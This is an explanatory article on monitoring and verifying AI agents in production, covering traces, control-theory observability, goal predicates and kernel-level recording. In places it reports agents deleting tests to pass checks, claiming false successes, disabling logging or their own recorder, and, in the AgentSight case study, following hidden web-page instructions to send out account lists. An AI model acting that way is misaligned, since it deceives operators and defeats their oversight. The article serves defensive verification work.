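# Observing and verifying what AI agents do in production

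## What it means to observe an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something in another system, such as a file store, a database or a network device. Organisations now let agents act on production systems, which customers and staff depend on, and keep large records of what the agents do there. Observing an agent means using those records and direct readings of the systems it accessed to work out what happened.

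Conventional software poses a milder version of the same problem. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) list how agents differ. Agents can behave differently when given the same input, and they act on outside systems, often irreversibly. A sufficiently capable agent under pressure may also report a success that never occurred, whereas a conventional program reports its status faithfully.

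### One run from goal to report

Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* defines an agent, at its simplest, as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes it context, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

Take an invented case. A company runs its web shop on two servers, and the shop's security certificate, the file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site, expires on Friday. An operator tells an agent to renew it. The run might go like this:

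1. The harness assembles the context (standing instructions, the operator's goal, descriptions of the available tools) and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns text that requests a tool call, here one that reads the certificate's expiry date. The harness runs the call and appends the result to the context.
3. The harness calls the model again with the longer context. The model requests a renewal from the certificate authority, the body that issues certificates. An error comes back: the authority could not reach the site on port 80, because the firewall blocks it.
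4. The model requests a firewall change that opens port 80. The tool returns "ok".
5. The model requests the renewal again, and this time the authority issues a new certificate.
6. The model requests a reload of the web server software, so that the shop starts using the new file. The tool returns "ok".
7. The model requests no further tool. It returns a final report, which says that the new certificate is live, and the harness ends the run.

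That makes six model calls and five tool calls. Nobody could have known those numbers beforehand because, as Steinder and Franke point out, the length, cost and path of the loop depend on what the model produces at each step.

The model only produced text, and the harness turned that text into actions on the firewall and the servers. This makes the harness a convenient place to keep records, since every request and every reply passes through it. But the harness can record a tool's effects only as the tool reports them. If the reload command reached only one of the two servers and the tool still returned "ok", the harness would hold exactly the record described above, and about half the shop's visitors would get an expired certificate on Saturday.

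### Metrics, logs, traces and spans

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. Most of the vocabulary predates agents, and much of it comes through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common tools for producing this data. *OpenTelemetry Foundations* (gelerion, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of telemetry. Metrics are periodic measurements and aggregates, which are useful for seeing trends. Logs are individual timestamped events with their details. Traces follow one request through all the services that handle it.

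OpenObserve's *Observability Glossary* defines a span as one named, timed operation with attributes and a parent, and a trace as the tree of spans that a single request produces. For the certificate run, the root span would cover the whole run, with six spans for model calls and five for tool calls beneath it, each with a start time, a duration and a status. OpenTelemetry publishes naming conventions for such spans, though they leave gaps. A log entry might record the new firewall rule and the second at which it took effect. A metric might give the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) that all the company's agents used that day. Traces, logs and metrics overlap. For example, Google Cloud computes some of its agent metrics, such as the count of model calls, from traces.

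Records like these are useful for finding waste and delay. IBM's *Why observability is essential for AI agents* gives the examples of an agent that makes 50 calls to outside services for a task that should need two or three, and another whose web searches take five seconds while every other step finishes in milliseconds. An engineer can find both faults from the telemetry alone, because it shows the number of calls and how long each one took.

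### Four questions on one dashboard

Operators want to know many things besides which calls an agent made. Google Cloud's account of agent observability lists tool usage, reasoning, policy enforcement and output quality together as things to monitor, and dashboards often show them side by side. They correspond to four questions that need different evidence: what the agent called, what changed, whether the operator permitted it, and why the agent did it.

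The trace is strong evidence of what the agent called, but it may not show everything a call set off. A single shell command can start a script that makes a hundred further changes, and a harness that records only its own calls will record only one span.

The question of what changed is about operational state, meaning the actual condition of the systems the agent acted on. In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes between the transcript and the outcome. The transcript is the complete record of a run, including tool calls and reasoning, while the outcome is the final state of the environment. An agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. To check the outcome for the web shop, someone has to connect to each server and read the certificate it presents.

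Whether an action was permitted depends on a rule that may not appear in the telemetry. The agent in the example opened a firewall port. The call served the goal, and it succeeded because the agent's credentials allowed it. But the span's success status does not show whether the operator would have accepted a wider opening to the internet in order to get the renewal. To answer that from its records, an organisation needs to write the rule down and log each decision made under it.

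Why the agent did it is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because "why" can mean either the input that led to the call or the computation inside the model. The trace contains a good candidate for the input, the error about port 80, and an engineer could test it by repeating the run several times with the error removed. Telemetry does not record the computation. Many models write out some reasoning before they request a tool, and that text is worth keeping, but it is another output of the model and may be an incomplete or wrong account of what produced the call. IBM describes decision logs as covering chosen actions, scores, tool selections, prompts and outputs, "without implying access to hidden reasoning".

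### The original meaning of observability

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, a system is called observable if an outsider can work out its internal state from its outputs over a finite stretch of time. Outputs are the quantities that someone can measure directly, such as the speed of a car. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, credits the concept to Rudolf Kalman in 1960. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman defined a system's state as the smallest collection of numbers that one must specify at a given time to predict the system's later behaviour.

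For a linear system that moves in discrete steps, there is a simple test. Write the system as

x(t+1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t)

where x(t) is the state at step t, a column of n numbers; the matrix A turns the state at one step into the state at the next; and the matrix C turns the state into the sensor readings y(t). The outsider knows A and C and sees the readings, but does not know the starting state x(0). The readings are then y(0) = Cx(0), y(1) = CAx(0), y(2) = CA²x(0) and so on. Stack the first n of these matrices on top of one another to form the observability matrix:

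O = [C; CA; CA²; … ; CAⁿ⁻¹]

with each semicolon starting a new block of rows. The system is observable if and only if O has rank n, that is, n linearly independent columns.

If two starting states differ by a vector that O sends to zero, their readings agree at every step, so no number of steps will tell them apart (Hogg 2025, *Advanced Control Systems*). If O has rank n, zero is the only such vector, so different starting states give different readings. The stack can stop at n blocks because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are combinations of the lower ones, so later readings add no new information. A state that is unobservable over n steps is therefore unobservable over any number of steps, which Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese state as a theorem in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*.

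Suppose, for example, that a system has two state variables. Let A be 0.5 times the identity matrix, so that each variable halves at every step, and let C = [1 1], so that the only sensor reads their sum. This could describe two servers, each with a backlog of requests that halves every minute, and a screen that shows only the total.

| Starting state | Sensor [1 1] | Added sensor [1 0] |
|---|---|---|
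| (1, 0) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 0, 0, 0, … |

If the only sensor reads the sum of the two variables, the two starting states always give identical readings. The observability matrix is [1 1; 0.5 0.5]. Its rows are multiples of each other, so its rank is 1, but the test requires 2. Sampling more often or for longer doesn't help, and neither does adding a second copy of the same sensor. Adding a sensor that reads only the first variable, [1 0], does help, because the first pair of readings then gives both variables: the second is the sum minus the first.

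More samples sometimes help. If the second backlog shrank to a quarter each minute while the first still halved, the state (1, 0) would give readings of 1 and 0.5, the state (0, 1) would give 1 and 0.25, and two readings of the total would be enough. Observability depends on both the system and its sensors, and it can also depend on the timing of the readings. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of an oscillating particle whose position someone samples at intervals of exactly half its period. Each reading is the previous one with its sign flipped, so the readings never reveal the velocity at those moments. A slightly different interval would reveal it.

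Two further results suggest that extra data won't make up for a missing sensor. Boyd (2012) shows in *Observability and state estimation* that known inputs make no difference in the linear case, because their effect can be subtracted from the readings. A complete list of the commands sent to the system therefore doesn't reduce the ambiguity about its starting state. Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between inputs and outputs identifies only the part of a system that the inputs can influence and the outputs reflect. The rest may be important. For systems whose rules change over time, he noted that two systems can respond identically to every input although one is stable and the other is not.

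The rank test does not apply to an agent, because an agent is not a linear system and nobody has an A or a C for a language model, a harness and a company's servers. *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (Hermann and Krener, 1977) extended the theory to nonlinear systems, but it still starts from known equations. The example shows only a logical point, which does not depend on matrices. If two situations leave the same record, any procedure that takes only the record as its input, whether an engineer's reading, a statistical test or a review by a stronger model, has no basis for telling them apart.

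The certificate run is such a case. If the reload tool returns "ok" whether one server reloads or both do, the traces of the good and bad runs can match word for word. A reviewer who has only the trace can honestly answer "undetermined", since any firmer verdict would rest on a guess about how reload tools usually behave. Connecting once to each server serves as the added sensor.

### The looser sense, and what else an operator needs

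Software teams use "observability" more loosely than Kalman did. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes it as understanding a system from the outside by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. By the primer's standard, an application is properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot an issue without adding more instrumentation. This is sensible for systems that nobody could describe with equations, but whether an application meets the standard depends on which issues have come up so far. Kalman's definition lets an engineer show in advance that a set of sensors is insufficient, whereas a software team usually learns this during an incident, when it finds that a field it needs is missing. Products that offer "agent observability" offer the looser kind, so experiments are needed to find out how much a fuller record helps people diagnose failures.

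Observability in either sense also differs from monitoring, verification and limits on action, which operators build on it or use alongside it. In monitoring, a person, a fixed rule or another model checks the records of runs and flags some for attention. A rule that flags every firewall change would have flagged the certificate run. Verification compares the operator's stated intent with evidence of operational state to determine whether the intent was met, not met or undetermined. A check of both servers would have found the old certificate but not the open port. Limits on action stop a call before it takes effect, for instance by giving the agent credentials that cannot alter the firewall.

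Which of these is useful depends on whether it comes before or after the agent acts. An alert that arrives after an agent has sent an email or deleted a production record lets the operator respond, but does not undo the act. Steinder and Franke therefore argue that safety and reliability have to come from the platform around the model, because the platform can enforce limits that a prompt can only request. They add that existing operating systems have no way to mark an operation as irreversible and require higher authority for it. Their paper proposes this approach but does not test it. Limits can also block useful work. Without access to the firewall, the agent in the example would have failed to renew the certificate and would have had to go back to the operator.

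That might well have been the better result, but we can't tell from the operator's request. The operator asked for a certificate to be renewed, and didn't mention the firewall or specify that both servers had to present the new file. Without such instructions, a monitor has no rule to apply and a verifier has nothing to compare with the state of the servers.

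## Stating what the agent is supposed to achieve

Long before agents existed, software testers faced the problem of telling whether what a program did was correct. They call this the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) collected 694 publications on it and related topics, the earliest from 1978, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define a test oracle as a predicate (a condition that is either true or false) that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and observed responses.

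Some oracles need no knowledge of what a program is for. A crash is a fault in almost any program, and the nearest equivalent for an agent is a tool call that returns an error. To find less obvious faults, the tester needs a standard, which can come from a specification, an earlier version of the program or, failing those, a person who knows what the program should do. An agent's trace doesn't supply that standard; for example, it may record every file the agent deleted, but not which files the company needs.

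Barr and colleagues also describe two ways an oracle can go wrong. Let G be an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and D the oracle the tester has. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a) for every run a, so that it accepts only correct runs. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a) for every run a, so that it accepts every correct run. Neither property is enough alone, because an oracle that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

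It is easy to define an agent's goal too strictly. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the same request can lead to different, equally acceptable results, so comparing them with one expected output would reject good work. A condition on the system's final state lets the agent reach that state in different ways.

### Goal, policy and plan

Suppose a company has a log server, which stores the log files of all its other machines. The server has a 1,000 GB disk, and 950 GB of it is full. An employee tells an agent to "free up space on the log server".

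In a case like this, "intent" can mean three different things. The first is the user's goal, which is to free up space. The second is the operator's standing policy, which applies to every task even if nobody repeats it. Here, the policy is to keep all logs for 90 days because the company's security staff need them to investigate break-ins. The third is the plan the agent inferred from the request, such as deleting the largest files first.

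A run can satisfy one of these and break another. If the largest files are last month's logs, the agent might delete 300 GB of them and leave 35% of the disk free. It would achieve the goal and follow its plan but break the policy, and a reviewer who compared its actions only with its plan would find nothing wrong. If the agent instead deleted only logs older than 90 days, it might find just 40 GB of them and stop with 9% of the disk free. It would comply with the policy but may well miss the goal.

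For verification, intent means the goal together with the policy. The plan can help explain a failure, but the model produced it, so it cannot be the standard for judging the model's work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, applies the same logic in its "safe success rate", the share of all tasks that an agent completed both correctly and within the safety rules. If the goal was 20% free space, neither of the two runs above would count as a success.

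### From a request to predicates

The instruction "Free up space on the log server" doesn't specify which disk the user means, how much space is enough, when the work must be finished, or what the agent may sacrifice to do it. The operator can settle these points one at a time.

The target comes first, because "the log server" is only a label, and the company may have two such machines or have reused an old name. The predicate should contain the machine's permanent identifier and name the disk. When Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) tested agents on a live data service in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, some models made this mistake by supplying a site's readable label instead of its internal identifier, and the service accepted the call without changing the target.

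The operator then sets the expected value as a number, at least 20% of the disk free, because "more free space than before" would be true after the agent deleted a single file. The operator also has to choose how to measure free space. The file system's count is safer than adding up the sizes of the deleted files, which can give the wrong answer because Linux does not release a deleted file's space while a program still has the file open.

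Then the operator lists the side effects that are off limits. The agent must not delete any log younger than 90 days, and it must not change any other host (any other machine on the network). To check the first condition, a program needs a list of the files that existed before the run. It should also catch an agent that empties a file without deleting it, so each listed log under 90 days old must still exist and still begin with the same contents, though it may have grown at the end. Other hosts change all the time for unrelated reasons, so the useful test for the second condition is whether the agent's credentials were used to change anything on them.

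Finally, the work has to be done by 02:00, perhaps because a nightly backup starts writing to the disk then. The deadline needs a date and a time zone.

Writing t₀ for the start of the run and T for 02:00, the result is:

1. At T, free space on the named disk ≥ 0.20 × the size of the disk.
2. For every log f that existed at t₀ and is younger than 90 days, f exists at T and begins with the contents it had at t₀.
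3. Between t₀ and T, the number of changes under the agent's credentials on any other host = 0.

Now drop the second line. The run that deleted 300 GB of last month's logs passes, provided it finished by 02:00, because 35% of the disk is free and no other host has changed. Dropping any of the other conditions lets through a different bad result:

| Condition left out | Bad result that now passes |
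|---|---|
| At least 20% free | The agent does nothing at all |
| No other host changed | The agent moves 300 GB of logs to a database server and fills that disk |
| Done by 02:00 | The backup fails on a full disk at 02:00, and the agent frees the space at noon |

The first row shows the common mistake of stating only what must not happen. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from programming, in which a language model wrote a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an automated test showed that an empty list always satisfies it. The corrected specification also requires every element found in both lists to appear in the result.

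The verdict on a run is "met" if all the conditions hold, "not met" if any is false, and "undetermined" if none is false but at least one could not be read. Suppose that nobody saved the list of files before the run. If 35% of the disk is free, the verdict is "undetermined", because the agent may have deleted recent logs. If only 9% is free, the verdict is "not met" whatever happened to the logs. Barr and colleagues also define their oracle as a partial function, which gives no answer for some runs. Counting an unreadable condition as a pass would make a run more likely to pass when the sensors are broken.

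Operators can also deal with missing information before the run. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) sketches a structured form for delegating a task, with separate fields for acceptance criteria, admissible evidence, procedure and authority. In its example, an agent rebooks an employee's travel after a meeting has moved. The form lets the agent use airline seat data only if it is less than 15 minutes old, and requires the agent to ask for the new meeting time if it is missing.

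### Who writes the conditions, and who checks them

The agent doing the work should not write the conditions it is checked against, and the operator should set them before the run begins. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that tests written by language models tend to capture what a program does rather than what its author intended. Such a test passes even when the code is faulty. Similarly, an agent that deleted last month's logs and then wrote its own condition could easily write "at least 20% of the disk is free", which would be true but would not reveal that the logs were gone.

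Some agents have also tampered with the standard. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so that an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Coding agents took shortcuts such as deleting tests. The same paper cites work showing that language models favour their own output when they act as judges, which is a reason not to use a second copy of the acting model as the only reviewer.

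But the operator can make mistakes too. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, and that users find this easier with concrete examples than with formulas. He describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method is easy to apply to agent tasks. Before the log-server run, someone could ask the operator, "If an 80 GB debugging log from 60 days ago is gone, is that acceptable?" If the operator says yes, the 90-day condition is too strict.

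The program that evaluates the conditions needs testing too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose checker computed the expected result by replaying a reference solution in the agent's environment, and never restored what it overwrote. If scoring happened after the session ended, the checker read the reference solution's state instead of the agent's. An operator can catch faults like this by running the checker on a few states with known verdicts, including some it should reject.

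### Translating requests with language models

Writing predicates by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. The results vary widely with the kind of rule.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested how well models translate English into linear temporal logic, a notation that expresses conditions over time with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They generated formulas at random, turned them into English sentences and asked models to recover the formulas. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 69% and GPT-5.5 recovered 67%, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Randomly generated formulas can be more complex than anything an operator would write, so these figures probably understate performance on ordinary requests.

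In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used sentences from real requirements documents that state who may do what with which records. A model filled in a fixed template for each sentence, and a conventional program turned the templates into rules. The rules were faithful to their source for 95.7% of 714 sentences, including those with minor problems such as a slightly too general name. Only 77.0% had no problems. The authors marked the output themselves, without seeing which system had produced it.

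The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but both the drop in accuracy on complex formulas and the good results on single sentences suggest giving a model one short condition at a time. The three lines for the log server are easier to translate and check than one long formula that combines them.

A mistranslated rule usually looks correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. Habib and colleagues reused a set of 120 planted errors in which a rule gave more access than the original sentence allowed, such as access to a patient's whole record instead of the patient's identifier. Checks of the rules' form caught 11 of them. A wrong rule may also have no effect. In the rule language of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), any fact that the system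 can't derive counts as false. If no component labels files "recent", a rule against deleting files with that label would therefore block nothing, and no error would appear.

Back-translation catches many of these mistakes. Habib and colleagues' system writes each rule back as a plain English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the original sentence states it. This found 109 of the 120 planted errors. The full check, which adds some simple fixed rules, found 26 of the 31 real errors in the system's own output and sent 75 sentences to a person. Adding a second judge from another model family raised the total to 27. However, the full check missed three of the four lost conditions in the set. Four cases is a very small sample, but a lost condition is the kind of error that let the deletion of last month's logs pass.

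A person who knows the policy should therefore confirm the result, which needs to be in a form they can read. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave reviewers a precise summary of the requests a policy allows. On the hardest part of their user study, accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93%.

Counting how often translated rules block an agent is a poor substitute for this review, because a high count could come from an accurate translation or from one that is far too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents and reported that the rules blocked nearly every run that tried to write to a record. They also warn that overly narrow rules make agents so much less useful that developers switch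 the protection off.

### Tasks that resist specification

Many requests have no complete specification. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of rules that are hard to check reliably. An operator can replace the first with "respond within ten minutes", but that is a different rule, and an agent could satisfy it with a quick but useless reply.

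Even the log-server conditions are incomplete. An agent could delete enough old logs to reach 20% and then switch off the logging service to keep the disk at that level. All three conditions would hold at 02:00, but the company would no longer be recording anything. The operator can add a condition that the newest log entry be less than five minutes old, but there will be other gaps, and an agent working towards the conditions may find them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs optimise for it.

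The conditions are still useful because they rule out the bad results that the operator thought of, and a program can check for those on every run. But a result can meet every condition and still be bad. Lahiri proposes matching the effort to the stakes, from a few example tests where a request is most ambiguous up to full formal specifications. For an agent that drafts a customer letter, a program might check only the recipient and the amounts, and leave the tone to a person. For an agent that deletes files, most of the checking should cover side effects, and the operator has to save the list of existing files before the agent starts.

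## Recording what the agent does, from inside and outside

The list of files that an operator saves before a run is read directly from the server. Most other records of the run are inside records, which come from the agent's own software, mainly the harness. Outside records come from systems the agent does not run, such as the operating system, the network or the service that receives a request. Inside records carry more context, because the harness holds the goal and the model's text, but a faulty or deceptive agent can distort them more easily than outside records.

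### The trace of one run

If a company runs agents from three vendors and each uses different field names, its engineers must write every query three times. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines shared names. In April 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development". Tools that emit version 1.36 or older should keep doing so by default, so two agents in one company may still use different names for the same thing. Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring software, announced support for version 1.40 in May.

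OpenTelemetry's conventions require only two fields on every span for a model call, the kind of operation and the provider. The span should also give the requested model and the conversation's identifier if they are available, and the type of error if the call ended in one. The conventions recommend adding the model that answered, its settings, the reason it stopped and the number of tokens in and out. The text itself (standing instructions, messages, replies and tool descriptions) is "opt-in", so it is recorded only if someone switches it on. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data.

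Suppose that the agent told to free up space on the log server has a single tool, which runs shell commands. With the text switched off, the trace might look like this:

| Span | Start | Duration | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent disk-helper | 01:10:00 | 27 s | conversation identifier |
| chat model-a | 01:10:00 | 3 s | 1,900 tokens in, 85 out; stopped to call a tool |
| execute_tool run_shell | 01:10:03 | 2 s | no error |
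| chat model-a | 01:10:05 | 6 s | 6,200 tokens in, 140 out; stopped to call a tool |
| execute_tool run_shell | 01:10:11 | 12 s | no error |
| chat model-a | 01:10:23 | 4 s | 6,400 tokens in, 60 out; finished |

In this invented run, the first shell command listed the log files and the second deleted some of them, but the trace contains neither command. The six rows could be the same whether the run deleted 40 GB of expired logs or 300 GB of last month's logs, apart from small differences in timing and token counts.

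Recording the command text helps only partly. If the second command was `find /var/log -size +1G -delete`, an engineer would know that the agent's rule was to delete every file under `/var/log` larger than about a gigabyte. The engineer would still need the list from before the run to know which files matched and how old they were.

"No error" means only that the tool finished without reporting a fault. The shell would report success for either deletion, because both carried out the command exactly. A successful call is therefore not evidence of a correct result.

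### Traces from the model's provider

Operators can get some of this ready-made. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company launched OpenTelemetry export in beta on 14 October 2026, for requests to its models and for sessions of Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. Some of the spans come from the code libraries that customers' programs use to call Claude, which support this in seven programming languages. Others come from Anthropic's interface, once the customer has entered a destination for them in the company's console.

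The spans from Anthropic's side should survive a bug in the customer's harness, because the harness does not write them. But they record less of what the agent does. When a customer runs its own tools, Anthropic's servers receive only the model's request for a tool call and whatever the harness later sends back as the result, so they cannot directly record what happens on the log server.

Anthropic documents a more detailed trace, also in beta, for agents that customers run on their own machines with its Agent SDK. Each tool call gets one span for the time it waited for permission and another for its execution. If an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, the subagent's spans appear beneath the call that started it. Separate log events record whether each call was allowed or denied, but not whether the rule behind that decision was right.

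The default settings can leave gaps in these records. Telemetry is off until the operator enables it. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the software drops the data without an error message. The software sends traces every five seconds by default, so if something kills the process, the unsent spans are lost, and those are often the ones an investigator would most want. Each event is attributed to the credential that called Anthropic, so in a service with a thousand users, every event identifies only the service unless the developer adds the user.

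*Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (Niemi) describes how the security team at Elastic, a search and monitoring company, collects such events from its own engineers' machines. The five event types are model requests, tool results, tool decisions, user prompts and errors. Claude Code, a programming agent, hides prompts and tool arguments by default, while Cowork, an agent for office work, includes full details automatically. The same query can therefore return a command's text for Cowork and a blank for Claude Code.

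### What a trace leaves out

Even with every option switched on, a trace doesn't record the actual effect of each call or most of the work done by the programs that the call starts. The Agent SDK passes the trace's identifier to each shell command so that a program's own spans can join the trace, but common programs such as `rm`, which deletes files, emit no spans.

A trace also shows little about how old the agent's information was. Many agents keep notes from earlier runs. Suppose an agent noted in March that the archive folder held only expired logs, and another team began storing current logs there in June. If the trace recorded prompt text, it would show that a later prompt included the note. But OpenTelemetry lists no field for the age of the information in a model call, so the March note would look current.

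Some gaps arise because operators often keep only a sample of traces to save money on storage. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that a sampling rule should have when a span starts, including the operation, provider and model, but none of them shows whether the run will go wrong. A rule that keeps one run in ten at random will, on average, keep one failed run in ten. A rule applied after a run ends can keep every run with an error, but it can still miss a run that deleted the wrong files without an error.

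Links between agents are easy to lose as well. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai et al., 2026) describes an IBM system in which specialised agents fetch data, draw charts and prune old traces. Each agent writes its own log, so an engineer following one request must join the logs of all the agents it reached. Passing a shared trace identifier with each message would make the logs straightforward to join. Hosted agents can have the same gap. LangChain, which makes software for building and tracing agents, notes that its integration with Claude Managed Agents traces only the top level of a session and does not yet fully support subagents.

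Sampling makes lost links worse. If three agents took part in an incident and the system independently keeps one in ten of each agent's traces, the chance of having all three traces is one in a thousand.

Sometimes no log survives, for instance when someone pastes an agent's text into a report and sends it to another company. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting the record in the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. An auditor who holds all the keys can recover which agent wrote which passage by scoring each stretch of text against every key and marking where the best match changes. The method assumes that every agent applies its key honestly, and it doesn't show what the agents did to files or servers.

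### Recording from within the agent's process

A developer might try to close these gaps with more instrumentation. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) takes this approach nearly to its limit. The software wraps each of an agent's public functions to log one entry when a call starts and another when it finishes or fails. To record requests to websites and databases, it also modifies common programming libraries while the agent runs. Finally, it extracts written reasoning from the model's replies.

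The design requires no changes to the agent's code and gives all entries a common format. But the paper reports no measurements, so its claim of minimal overhead is untested, and it doesn't show how many faults the extra entries would help find. Recording the model's reasoning also depends on the provider. With Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, Anthropic omits the model's reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary.

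A deeper limitation is that the recorder runs inside the program it records. If a library reports a successful write that never reached the disk, AgentTrace will log it as successful. An agent with a shell may also be able to stop the recorder, edit its files or change where it sends the data. An agent might interfere with the record without intending any harm. For example, if told to free up disk space, it might reasonably delete a large local file that happens to be the log of its own actions. Steinder and Franke therefore assign the audit record to the platform as well.

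A gateway, a server through which the agent must send its requests, is a partial remedy. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one that logs model calls, as well as tool calls made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. Clients only need to change the address they send requests to. This is the vendor's own account. The gateway logs only what passes through it, so it would not record a shell command run on the log server.

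### Recording from the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's activity from the operating system rather than from inside the agent. However an agent is coded, it must go through the network to reach its model and through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or start programs. AgentSight records at those two points using eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they will end and will not corrupt memory.

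It works in five steps:

1. One eBPF program attaches to the two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that send and receive data. It copies prompts just before the library encrypts them and replies just after the library decrypts them, so AgentSight doesn't have to break the encryption.
2. A second eBPF program records kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or making a network connection.
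3. A filter in the kernel follows the family tree of processes. It passes on only events from the agent, the programs it started, the programs those started, and so on.
4. An ordinary program outside the kernel joins the two streams. It links an event to a model reply if the process descends from the agent, if the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and if the event contains a file name, address or command from the reply.
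5. A second language model reads the joined record, with instructions to act as a security analyst, and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

On the log server, this would show which programs the agent's script started, not just that the agent ran it. An operator should still check the list of recorded events. The paper gives the kernel calls for opening files, making connections and starting programs as examples, but not the one for deleting a file. The `find` command above deletes files without starting another program for each, so a recorder that covered only those example calls could miss the deletions themselves.

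To measure the cost, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%, hence the paper's claim of less than 3%. The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. A model's response time can easily vary by a second, so the 1.1-second difference in the code-writing task may be partly chance. The slowdown does appear to be small, but the figures exclude the cost of running the second model, which the paper mentions as a challenge without giving a number.

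The paper also reports three case studies. In the first case, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page. The page contained hidden text with instructions to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave them a high attack score. In the second case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third case, six programming agents worked on one project and produced 3,153 merged events, which showed that some agents were waiting for others to release locked files.

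In each of these cases there was something to find, and the paper does not report how often the second model raises an alarm about harmless runs. An operator with a thousand runs a day would need to know that rate. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of them, someone would have to investigate 20 false alarms a day.

The design has other limits. The family tree loses track of work that an agent hands to a program that is already running. For example, a command that restarts a service sends a request to the system's service manager, so the new process descends from the manager instead of the agent. A job that the agent schedules for 3 a.m. also falls outside the time window. When several agents share a machine, events within half a second of one agent's reply may belong to another agent's work, and matching the arguments resolves only some of these cases.

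The probe on the model traffic works only for the encryption libraries it covers, and it may miss part of the conversation. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced message threads in beta. With these, its servers keep the conversation and each request carries only the new messages, so a probe that starts halfway through a thread would miss the earlier messages.

Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they monitor "tamper-proof". That is too strong if the agent has administrator rights on the same machine, because it can then stop the program that collects the events. Even if the record of deletions were complete, someone would still have to check it against the 90-day rule.

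### Records kept by other machines

Machines the agent cannot administer also keep records. Many networks produce flow logs, which list each connection's two addresses, ports, start and end times and size in bytes, but not its contents. The service that receives a request usually logs who connected and what they asked for.

Suppose that the agent frees up space by moving 300 GB of logs to a database server, which breaks the condition that no other host may change. The move runs from 01:10 to 01:50. Four records might show the following:

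| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harness trace | One shell call of 40 minutes, no error | Where the data went, if the text is off |
| Kernel events on the log server | A copying program, started by the agent, connected to the database server | Whether the other server kept the data |
| Flow log | 300 GB went from the log server to the database server | Which program sent it, and what it was |
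| Database server's own log | The agent's account logged in and wrote files | Why the agent did it |

The database server's log is direct evidence about the condition, because the change took place on that machine. It is also the only one of the four that records which account was used there. But if five agents share one account, the log doesn't show which of them made the change, so each agent should have its own credentials.

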